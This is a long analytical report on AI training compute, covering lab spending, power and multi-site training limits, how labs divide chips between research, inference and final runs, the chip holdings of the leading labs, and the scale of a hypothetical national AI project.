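Spending has sped up so far. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that by late 2026 OpenAI's spending on computing was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. At threefold growth, the original extrapolation would reach $1 trillion in about 2029 instead of 2030. This is evidence against an early slowdown, but the steps with the longest delays are still ahead. The estimate for large data centres has held up better. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build.

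### Joining several sites into one run

A developer that cannot find 10 GW in one place may be able to find a few hundred megawatts in each of many places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls training across many sites "distributed" when one organisation coordinates them all. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical network of 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. About 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic network would join them. The sites would hold about 3.7 million of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilisation.

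Every site keeps a full copy of the model and processes part of each batch. The sites then exchange their proposed adjustments, combine them and begin the next batch. In the example, a batch takes about 4.8 seconds to process and the exchange takes about 0.22 seconds. Light needs only 0.024 seconds of that to travel through the fibre. Transmitting the adjustments for a model with 72 trillion parameters takes most of the rest, and requires links with 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Even if the chips stood idle during every exchange, the run would take at most five days longer.

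The network linking the sites would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers. Practical problems are a bigger obstacle than the price, because more links can fail, the software is more complicated, and the developer needs permits in many places. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to fill the largest single sites they can get and to link sites mainly for runs above 10 GW. Linking sites could help companies avoid some of the delays that come with very large loads. In the United States, requests to connect 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process.

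Companies have already split training across data centres on a smaller scale. Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters at two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Kryś, Sharma and Egan also list GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models trained in more than one data centre. In June 2026, however, Epoch AI described clusters that span several campuses as uncommon and shown to work only below the frontier.

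Linking sites lets a training run exceed the 1 to 5 GW limit at one campus, but the run still needs enough electricity across all the sites, and one organisation must control a great deal of hardware. Volunteers who pool their machines over the public internet have much slower connections. Such projects are growing about 20-fold a year, but Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to gather as much computing power as the leading labs this decade.

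### A projection built up from gigawatts

In 2026 an independent analyst posted a projection online that starts from the power one leading lab might have, rather than national supply. The analyst assumes the main stage of training lasts three months, uses 8-bit numbers and achieves 40% utilisation. Rubin and Feynman are the Nvidia generations after Blackwell.

| Year of model | Power for the run | Chips | Training compute (FLOP) |
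|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 200,000 H100s, or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 2027 | 1 GW | Blackwell | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | 3 GW | Blackwell | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029 | 5 GW | Rubin | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030 | 7 GW | Rubin | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| 2031 | 11 GW | Feynman | 2.2 × 10²⁹ |

For 2028, a gigawatt supports about 800,000 Blackwell processors, each with a peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second:

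3 × 800,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP

In this projection, compute grows about 3.9-fold a year until 2028 and 2.2-fold a year until 2030. Growth slows mainly because the lab's total power increases more slowly, from 10 GW at the end of 2027 to 17 GW at the end of 2028, 28 GW at the end of 2029 and 40 GW at the end of 2030.

The analyst's result for 2030 is half of Epoch AI's 2 × 10²⁹, mostly because the analyst assumes a shorter run. Epoch AI's central calculations use six months or more, and doubling the analyst's three months would give the same total. Epoch AI's assumptions imply about 2.4 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt in 2030, close to the roughly 2.5 million implied by the analyst's figures for Rubin. Other forecasts give similar amounts of power. Epoch AI and EPRI expected the largest run of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW, and Epoch AI extrapolated from past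 supercomputers to a machine of 9 GW. Both forecasts extend trends in what developers build, so they are not evidence that the grid could supply the power.

Epoch AI's 8 GW and the analyst's 7 GW are close partly by coincidence. The 2024 study assumes a company with about 10 GW that gives 80% of it to one run, while the analyst assumes a company with 28 GW that gives a quarter. If the larger company interrupted its other work to give 80% of its power to one run, that run would draw about 22 GW and reach roughly 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in three months, about three times the compute that the analyst expects.

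### The 2024 assumptions two years later

Power capacity for AI has grown faster than the study projected. The study estimated that about 30 GW would be available for AI in the United States in 2030, while Epoch AI and EPRI later considered more than 50 GW plausible. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for one site's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest site in mid-2026 had about 1.1 GW. If the doubling continued, one site would pass 5 GW in 2028, two years before the study's 2030 date for that upper limit.

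Known construction plans support much of the analyst's projection. In November 2026, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis was the largest known AI data centre, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, it could perform about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, more than the analyst projects for 2027. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. It could then perform 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days, enough for the run projected for 2028 to take place at that site alone. Such dates often slip, but the projection does not depend on one company having a whole site to itself.

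Chip supply has grown at a rate near the top of the study's range. If production grows 30% to 100% a year and chips get 44% faster each year, the computing power of new chips grows 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock also grew 2.5-fold a year, it would rise from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 780 million at the end of 2029. A single run using 26% of that stock, the study's central estimate, would use about 200 million H100-equivalents, twice the study's median projection.

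To sustain that growth, spending on chips would have to rise 1.7-fold a year, or almost fivefold between 2026 and 2029, even though a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much AI computing each year. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capital expenditure on AI was already close to $1 trillion a year. In August 2026, it did not expect financing to be the immediate obstacle, but chips, power and money were all under strain that year, and the study's calculations did not account for investors' willingness to pay.

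Its assumption about how much one developer could control has not yet come true for the independent labs, since OpenAI held 10% to 15% of the supply at the end of 2025, well below a third. A lab with a share that small can grow faster than the total supply by taking more of it. Epoch AI warned that this would become harder within a few years, once the top labs held much of the world's computing power, because their growth would then depend on how fast factories could make chips.

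The outlook for data is less clear. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* called the shortage of data surmountable with synthetic data, images and video, and forecast that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models when it was published. The analyst is more pessimistic and assumes only 200 trillion tokens of distinct data. Many recent models also need more text for the same compute because they are sparse, meaning that they use a small part of their parameters for each token. The analyst calculates that the ideal 2030 run would use 2,000 trillion tokens. Without that much data, the developer would make the model larger and repeat the available data about three times. The run could still use 10²⁹ FLOP, but the model would gain less from them.

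Latency looks even less likely to matter. The 2024 study's simplest calculations used batches of 60 million tokens, but Epoch AI's later work on linked sites drew on newer research suggesting that a run with 2,000 trillion tokens could use batches of 1.1 billion. With larger batches, a run needs fewer steps that have to happen one after another.

Actual runs have stayed close to the trend. Fourfold annual growth from Llama 3.1 would have put the largest run of mid-2026 at about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest known run then was xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10²⁶, though the analyst thinks unpublished runs had reached 1.3 × 10²⁷. Supplies of power and chips have both grown faster than the study assumed in its central case, so the gap between the largest feasible run and the largest actual one has probably widened since 2024.

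## Why the largest runs of 2025 used a small part of labs' computing

OpenAI had far more chips in 2025 than in 2024, yet it probably trained GPT-5, its main model of that year, with less compute than GPT-4.5. It released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, in the online publication Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives no exact figure for either model but concludes that GPT-4.5 very likely used more. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was still growing, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

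### Better returns from a small base

Developers train a language model in two stages. The model learns to predict text in pretraining, then learns to follow instructions and solve problems in post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as writing code, and the developer's software adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely.

Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Around September of that year, researchers found better ways to train reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. After that, tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the pretraining would cost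 another $400 million, while tripling the post-training would cost another $4 million. Epoch AI also estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining tenfold without losing performance, which would lower the total in this example from $202 million to $22 million. This estimate is rough, rests on limited data, and varies from one test to another.

OpenAI's models show how much post-training could add. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the effect across reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equally good pretraining, scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov was unsure whether the result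 would hold for the leading labs' closed models.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did not apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 because it could not do so in time. In reinforcement learning a model has to attempt a huge number of tasks, so every experiment takes longer and costs more with a larger model. The tasks themselves also take time to design. OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models had been outperforming its own at coding and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and saw this as a disaster. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

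Labs could scale up post-training with little additional compute only for a short time. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would grow from a hundredth of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months, and tripling it would then take as much compute as tripling pretraining. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

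### How OpenAI divided its computing in 2024

OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. Epoch AI estimated the breakdown from press reports of documents OpenAI had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research computing whose cost OpenAI was spreading over several years' accounts. Epoch AI assumed "several" meant two, so it counted the last item as $2 billion. Adding the $3 billion for training gives $5 billion for research compute.

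To find out how much of the $5 billion went to final runs, Epoch AI listed the models OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, allowing for the delay between training a model and releasing it. GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive. With the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for the number of H100s, the length of the run and the rental price, it cost:

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

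For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the cost of training from the compute used. Its estimate for GPT-4o is 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $14 million to $69 million at $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation. The first reasoning models added only 1% to 30% to the compute used to train the models they started from.

The final runs together cost about $480 million, or 9.6% of research compute. That total depends heavily on GPT-4.5, whose run could have cost from $130 million, using the low end of every range, to $1.2 billion, using the high end. The accounting matters less. Final runs took about 7% of research compute if OpenAI was spreading its research costs over four years instead of two, and 12% if the $1 billion was the whole cost. The investor documents dated from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter were a forecast. But OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion that year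 and was losing a lot of money, which fits a computing bill of this size.

A run that accounts for a tenth of the year's spending can use a larger share of the chips while it is under way. At $2 an hour, $5 billion rents about 285,000 H100s for a year. The GPT-4.5 run probably lasted from May to September, and its 63,000 chips were 22% of that number. If OpenAI used 100,000 chips, the top of Epoch AI's range, the share was 35%.

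### MiniMax and Z.ai

Like OpenAI, two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent most of their research compute on work other than final training runs. Both had to disclose their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Because they publish most of their models, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) could estimate the cost of each final run from its FLOP.

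| Lab | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax's higher share depends on one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind those models. Z.ai's true share may be lower than the table shows, because its disclosed spending covers only computing bought from other companies and it also owns some machines.

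Denain and Wu expected labs behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can copy what works. MiniMax fits that prediction. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's model, to train its own. Z.ai doesn't fit, and three companies are too few to show whether the prediction is right.

All three percentages are shares of spending, and a dollar buys less computation in experiments than in a final run. Chips sit idle between experiments and while researchers look for bugs, whereas engineers tune a final run to keep the chips busy. If OpenAI's other research got half as many operations per dollar as its final runs, the final runs accounted for about 18% of the operations, compared with 9.6% of the spending.

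### Why a lab keeps chips out of its largest run

By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them, and more likely about half, for three months. He told Transformer that such a run would have been "pretty irresponsible". By one estimate, inference used 44% of OpenAI's compute. If 250,000 GPUs had gone to the run and 220,000 to inference, only 30,000 would have remained for all the company's experiments.

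The experiments reduce the risk of wasting a large run. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that a lab wants to be sure it has the right algorithms before it pays for a large run. Research can also make training much more efficient. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, six years of research had the same effect as using 44 times as much compute.

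Each of Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, which costs about $14 at $2 an hour and 40% utilisation. Labs cannot do all their research so cheaply, because some improvements barely show in small models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for sparse models, which might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. At the same hourly price and utilisation, the smaller test would cost about $140 and the larger one $14 million. A lab that tries dozens of ideas at the larger scale can easily spend more on testing than on the final run.

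Taking chips from inference means giving up revenue. OpenAI's margin on computing for paying users rose from about 35% in January 2024 to 70% in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins*. At 70%, every dollar spent serving those users brings in $3.33. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that inference cost OpenAI $4 billion while GPT-5 was its main model, about ten times the cost of GPT-4.5's final run. That sum includes inference for free users. Taking chips from them would give up less revenue, though a lab that cut them off might lose them to a rival. Anthropic has just as much reason to keep its customers. It earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure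 Expense* (2026).

A larger run also tends to produce a larger model, and the servers of 2024 could not run very large models cheaply. To generate each token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory, which is fast only within a group of closely linked chips. The independent analyst whose projection to 2031 started from gigawatts assumes that half of a server's memory holds parameters, at half a byte each. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold 640 billion parameters. A developer can spread a model across several servers in sequence, but each extra server slows the answer. For a speed of up to 80 tokens a second, the analyst allows two H100 servers, or about 1.3 trillion parameters.

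A run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is within the range of estimates for GPT-4.5, would ideally produce a sparse model with 4.2 trillion parameters. The developer could either make the model smaller than ideal or accept one that was slow and expensive to run. Slow generation also makes reinforcement learning harder, because the model has to write out many attempts. Two of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which join 72 GPUs each, raised the limit on model size to about 27 trillion parameters, but these racks were only beginning to arrive when OpenAI released GPT-4.5.

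Labs can still do large training runs despite these limits on serving. A lab can train a large model, use it to teach a smaller one (a technique called distillation), and sell access only to the smaller one. Epoch AI mentions this option as a reason to doubt that serving costs greatly affected the size of GPT-5.

A shortage of pretraining text probably did not limit the largest runs of 2025. The analyst estimates that a run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 110 trillion tokens, and that about 200 trillion were available. Good tasks for reinforcement learning were much scarcer.

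Pretraining had also begun to look disappointing. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, although the largest runs were growing fivefold a year. The largest runs often did not produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat its competitors. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, whose 2022 paper had predicted that growth in compute would soon slow, told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result.

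### Whether a lab could release the chips

These facts support two conclusions about the overhang. One is that labs have slack, since they could reassign chips from experiments and produce a much larger model within months. The other is that the experiments make a large run worth doing, so a lab could reassign very few of those chips without getting a worse model for its money.

Even if every research chip were spare, a lab's spare computing was far smaller than the hundredfold gap of the 2020 debate. If OpenAI had left inference alone and used all 285,000 of its research chips for GPT-4.5, the run would have been about 4.5 times as large. Using half of them would have made it 2.3 times as large. The gap widened in 2025, because $9 billion rents about 510,000 H100s at the same price, enough to train a model with eight times GPT-4.5's computing in the same number of days. Epoch AI noticed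 this at the time and warned that growth in training compute "could come back with a vengeance".

Labs do move chips between projects when they want to. According to the aggregator gentic.news, OpenAI stopped work on its video generator, Sora, and gave up a $1 billion investment from Disney to free computing for GPT-5.5. Grok 4 is better evidence, because xAI spent about $500 million training it, roughly as much as OpenAI spent on all its final training runs in the earlier estimate.

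Pausing experiments also sets a lab back less than it first appears. A lab that diverts its chips to a large run for three months loses three months of new results, but it can still use its earlier results in that run. Denain and Wu similarly argue that competitors could reproduce a leading lab's model for a fraction of the original cost once they knew what worked.

But this assumes that the lab has already found a method that works at the larger size. Without one, extra compute may achieve little, as Grok 4 shows. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) takes the same view of research in general, attributing progress to the ability to keep improving models rather than to any single model. Labs have an interest in describing their research as indispensable, but Microsoft's researchers were explaining how they had built a model, not defending the size of their largest run.

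The amount of computing a lab could release probably also changes over time. It is small while researchers are still looking for a better method and grows once they find one, because the next sensible step is to run it on as many chips as possible.

### The return to larger pretraining in 2026

OpenAI's record for 2026 is the best available test. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, reports the pretraining loss of the lab's models since GPT-3.5. The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower number means better predictions.

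Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

OpenAI's slow progress in pretraining fits the account that it put its effort elsewhere in 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that GPT-5.5 was about level with GPT-4.5. OpenAI had probably finished training GPT-4.5 in September 2024, so it took about a year and a half to match its best pretraining, even though its research budget was growing fast.

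The chart has weaknesses. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the change in slope came from the way OpenAI measured it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the lab changed how it divides text into tokens, and it admits that the sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the pattern. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning entirely. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own lab's curve in reply.

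If the acceleration is real, it could have come from larger runs or from better methods. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks it came from both, one after the other. In gw's account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problems and put two years of research into Spud. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud in similar terms around March 2026. After Spud, according to gw, OpenAI had a "compute overhang" and used it in one or more larger runs that led to GPT-6.2.

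The timing makes this plausible. gw puts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, and large runs usually take three or four. That leaves little time for another long round of research, so much of the second improvement probably came from using more chips with methods OpenAI already had. In the two years before Spud, however, OpenAI had the money and many of the chips for a larger run but could not make good use of them until its researchers had solved the technical problems.

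The size of the new runs would show how much spare computing OpenAI freed up. You expected no new run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027, while the analyst thinks unpublished runs passed that size by mid-2026. OpenAI's chart doesn't settle this because it shows only when each model appeared and how well it predicted code. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

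## How much of the world's AI computing one training run could use

The labs do not publish the size of their largest runs of 2026, but no run can use more chips than its developer can obtain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated how many H100-equivalents each of the five best-supplied labs had. The figures count the chips a lab uses, whoever owns them, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. The estimates for the end of 2024 come from the accompanying methodology.

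| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 203,000 | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

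The five medians for 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 20 million sold worldwide, of which 12 to 16 million were running.

### How Epoch AI counts the chips

Epoch AI estimates the world total mainly from sales. For Nvidia, which had sold more than 13 million of the 20 million, it splits each quarter's revenue among the different GPU models and divides by their estimated prices. Nvidia's own statements about its chip shipments roughly confirm the result. The figures for Amazon's Trainium are the weakest, because Amazon discloses little and few analysts cover it. The total is slightly inflated because Epoch AI does not subtract worn-out chips, though leaving out the smaller designers has a slight opposite effect.

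Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's disclosed figure of 1.9 gigawatts very probably covers only computing equipment, but allows a 10% chance that it includes cooling and other overheads. It then assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. The mix matters because a megawatt runs about 690 H100s, but enough of the newer GB200s to equal about 1,200. For the whole fleet, after small adjustments to the power figure:

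1,950 MW × 890 H100-equivalents per MW ≈ 1.74 million

Anthropic's 1.19 million comes from the same kind of calculation, using the 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's memo to investors. About half of that power probably ran Trainium 2 chips, which do less work per watt than Nvidia's latest. Amazon's campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic rented many other chips from Amazon and Google, so a total above a million is plausible. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on computing in 2025 as OpenAI did. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to spending, Anthropic would have had about 730,000, which is below the interval. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips.

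The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta involve more guesswork. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 69% were running. Its chief financial officer has said that about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall:

4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million

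Meta's figure depends on a similar guess that about half its working chips went to its AI lab and most of the rest to recommending posts and advertisements. The estimate for xAI is the most reliable because SpaceX has disclosed most of the chip counts.

If 16 million chips were running, the five labs had 6.1 million of them, or 38%. If chips take six months to install, the total could have been as low as 12 million, but Google and Meta would also have had fewer working chips, leaving the five labs with about 5.6 million, or 47%. The labs' counts leave out chips that Microsoft used to sell access to OpenAI's models, which could have added up to a quarter to OpenAI's fleet. With those included, the five labs could have had about half.

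### The gap in FLOP

An H100 working at 40% of its 16-bit peak for 90 days performs:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could therefore have completed a run of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and 16 million chips could have completed one of about 5 × 10²⁸. Grok 4, the largest run with a public estimate, used about 5 × 10²⁶, so the gap is about elevenfold for OpenAI and a hundredfold for the world. Jones also estimated a hundredfold gap in 2020, but his estimate was for what one company could afford.

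The amount of compute used to train Grok 4 is uncertain because xAI's statements about it were vague. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 114,000 chips running for 90 days. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, those hours would yield only 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the figure of 5 × 10²⁶ implies either better utilisation or some 8-bit arithmetic. Comparing chip-hours instead of FLOP avoids having to assume a utilisation rate or number format, and gives somewhat wider gaps of about 15-fold for OpenAI and 140-fold for the world.

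Mismatched dates cause a larger error. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so it trained the model on chips installed by the first half of that year, before most of the 2025 expansion. OpenAI's 386,000 chips at the end of 2024 could have done 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, only 2.4 times the compute used to train Grok 4. An estimate based on OpenAI's spending gives 506,000 chips, with an interval of 297,000 to 773,000, which would raise the ratio to about three. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, so about 4 to 5.3 million chips were running at the start of the year.

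Switching to 8-bit numbers then doubles every ceiling:

| Chips available for 90 days | 16-bit run (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 | Multiple with 8-bit training |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, end of 2024 | 6.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 | 5 |
| World, end of 2024 | 1.2–1.7 × 10²⁸ | 25–33 | 50–66 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 11 | 22 |
| Five labs, end of 2025 | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | 38 | 76 |
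| World, end of 2025 | 3.7–5.0 × 10²⁸ | 75–100 | 150–200 |

The same run can appear to leave a 1.3-fold or a 200-fold gap. By the measure in the first row, xAI had little slack when it trained Grok 4. The run took about 80% of what its whole fleet could have done in a quarter, or 56% measured in chip-hours. The share was lower if training lasted longer than 90 days. xAI had far fewer customers to serve than OpenAI, which had more reasons to divide its chips between research, training and inference.

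The last column is relevant if a lab would train in 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI understands that major labs now widely do, so a new run could get most of the extra speed. But if the largest existing run also used 8-bit numbers, the doubling in speed applies to both sides of the ratio and cancels out.

The independent analyst who projected training runs from gigawatts thinks unpublished runs had reached 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026, using the equivalent of 200,000 H100s for three months in 8-bit numbers. Such a run would have started around the beginning of 2026, when OpenAI had about 9 times as much computing capacity as the run would have used, and the world had 60 to 80 times as much. The dates and number formats in this comparison match better than those in the Grok 4 comparison, but no lab has confirmed a run of that size.

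All these ceilings are also for a 90-day run. Using the same chips for almost nine months, about the longest run Epoch AI considers worthwhile, would nearly triple the ceilings.

### Why nobody can hire all the chips

A training run on most of the world's AI chips is physically possible. The 23-site network described earlier, with 3.7 million Blackwell GPUs, would have the computing power of about 9 million H100s, more than half of the AI computing power running worldwide at the end of 2025. But such a run would be difficult because the existing chips belong to companies that use them for other things.

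Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A single developer would need all five to cooperate to use that share for one training run. But Google and Meta run competing labs, and Amazon and Microsoft develop their own models and also rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic. A government could gather most of the chips more easily because ownership is so concentrated, since it would have to deal with only a handful of companies.

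Contracts tie up much of what the owners are willing to rent. The research firm SemiAnalysis calls five-year terms typical for large AI customers, so a lab that wants more chips this year must wait for new ones or persuade somebody to give up theirs. That is expensive. Google, which has more AI chips than anyone, agreed in 2026 to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October. Epoch AI presumes that these are Blackwells, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s:

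$920 million ÷ (280,000 × 730 hours) ≈ $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour

This is more than twice the usual $2. At the higher price, renting 16 million H100-equivalents for 90 days would cost about $156 billion, and trying to rent them all would drive the price up much further. Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on computing in all of 2026.

The chips' locations also limit how many one training run could use. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing has ended up in the United States and 10% in China, according to Epoch AI. An American developer would be unlikely to get access to the Chinese share. If the same percentages applied to the working stock at the end of 2025, the United States had 9 to 12 million H100-equivalents, spread across many data centres. Amazon's Indiana campus, among the largest, held about 3% of the world's running chips, so it would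 take 34 campuses of that size to hold 16 million H100-equivalents.

Joining these sites would require new fibre and equipment that most of them lack. Network suppliers are working on the problem. Counterpoint Research describes a Broadcom router chip meant to connect clusters of more than 200,000 processors across several data centres, but a pool of 16 million would be about 80 times larger. The pool would also contain chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which differ in speed and software. In a single run, the faster chips would often have to wait for the slower ones. A developer that used only Nvidia chips would lose about a third of the total.

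Even an owner with chips in the right place has other uses for them. Meta says AI recommendations caused much of a 30% rise in the time people spend on Instagram videos, and its advertising business brings in more than $200 billion a year. By Epoch AI's estimates, about 830,000 of Meta's H100-equivalents were doing this kind of work. Renting them out for 90 days at $2 an hour each would earn $3.6 billion. Meta would lose money if turning off the recommendations cut its advertising revenue for the quarter by more than about 7%.

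User demand for language models makes it even harder to free up chips for a training run. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

In its 2024 study of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI assumed that one company could gather 10% to 40% of the supply. With 16 million chips in total, that share would allow a training run of 5 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 16-bit precision, or 10 to 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4. OpenAI already had roughly enough chips for the low end of that range, but the high end would require one developer to take over as many chips as all five labs used at the end of 2025.

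### What a national project could train

A government could override some of these obstacles. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) calculated how large a training run such a project could carry out by the end of 2027 if it gathered the private sector's chips and had ample money and political support. They did not predict or recommend such a project.

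At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today, and NASA's budget during the Apollo programme reached 0.8%, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho's first estimate assumes three years of spending at the Apollo rate. Hardware takes 80% of the money, and each year's chips do 30% more work per dollar than the last. A dollar initially buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second in 16-bit numbers, and the final factor of 2 is for 8-bit training. A run of 100 days at 40% utilisation then gives:

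0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

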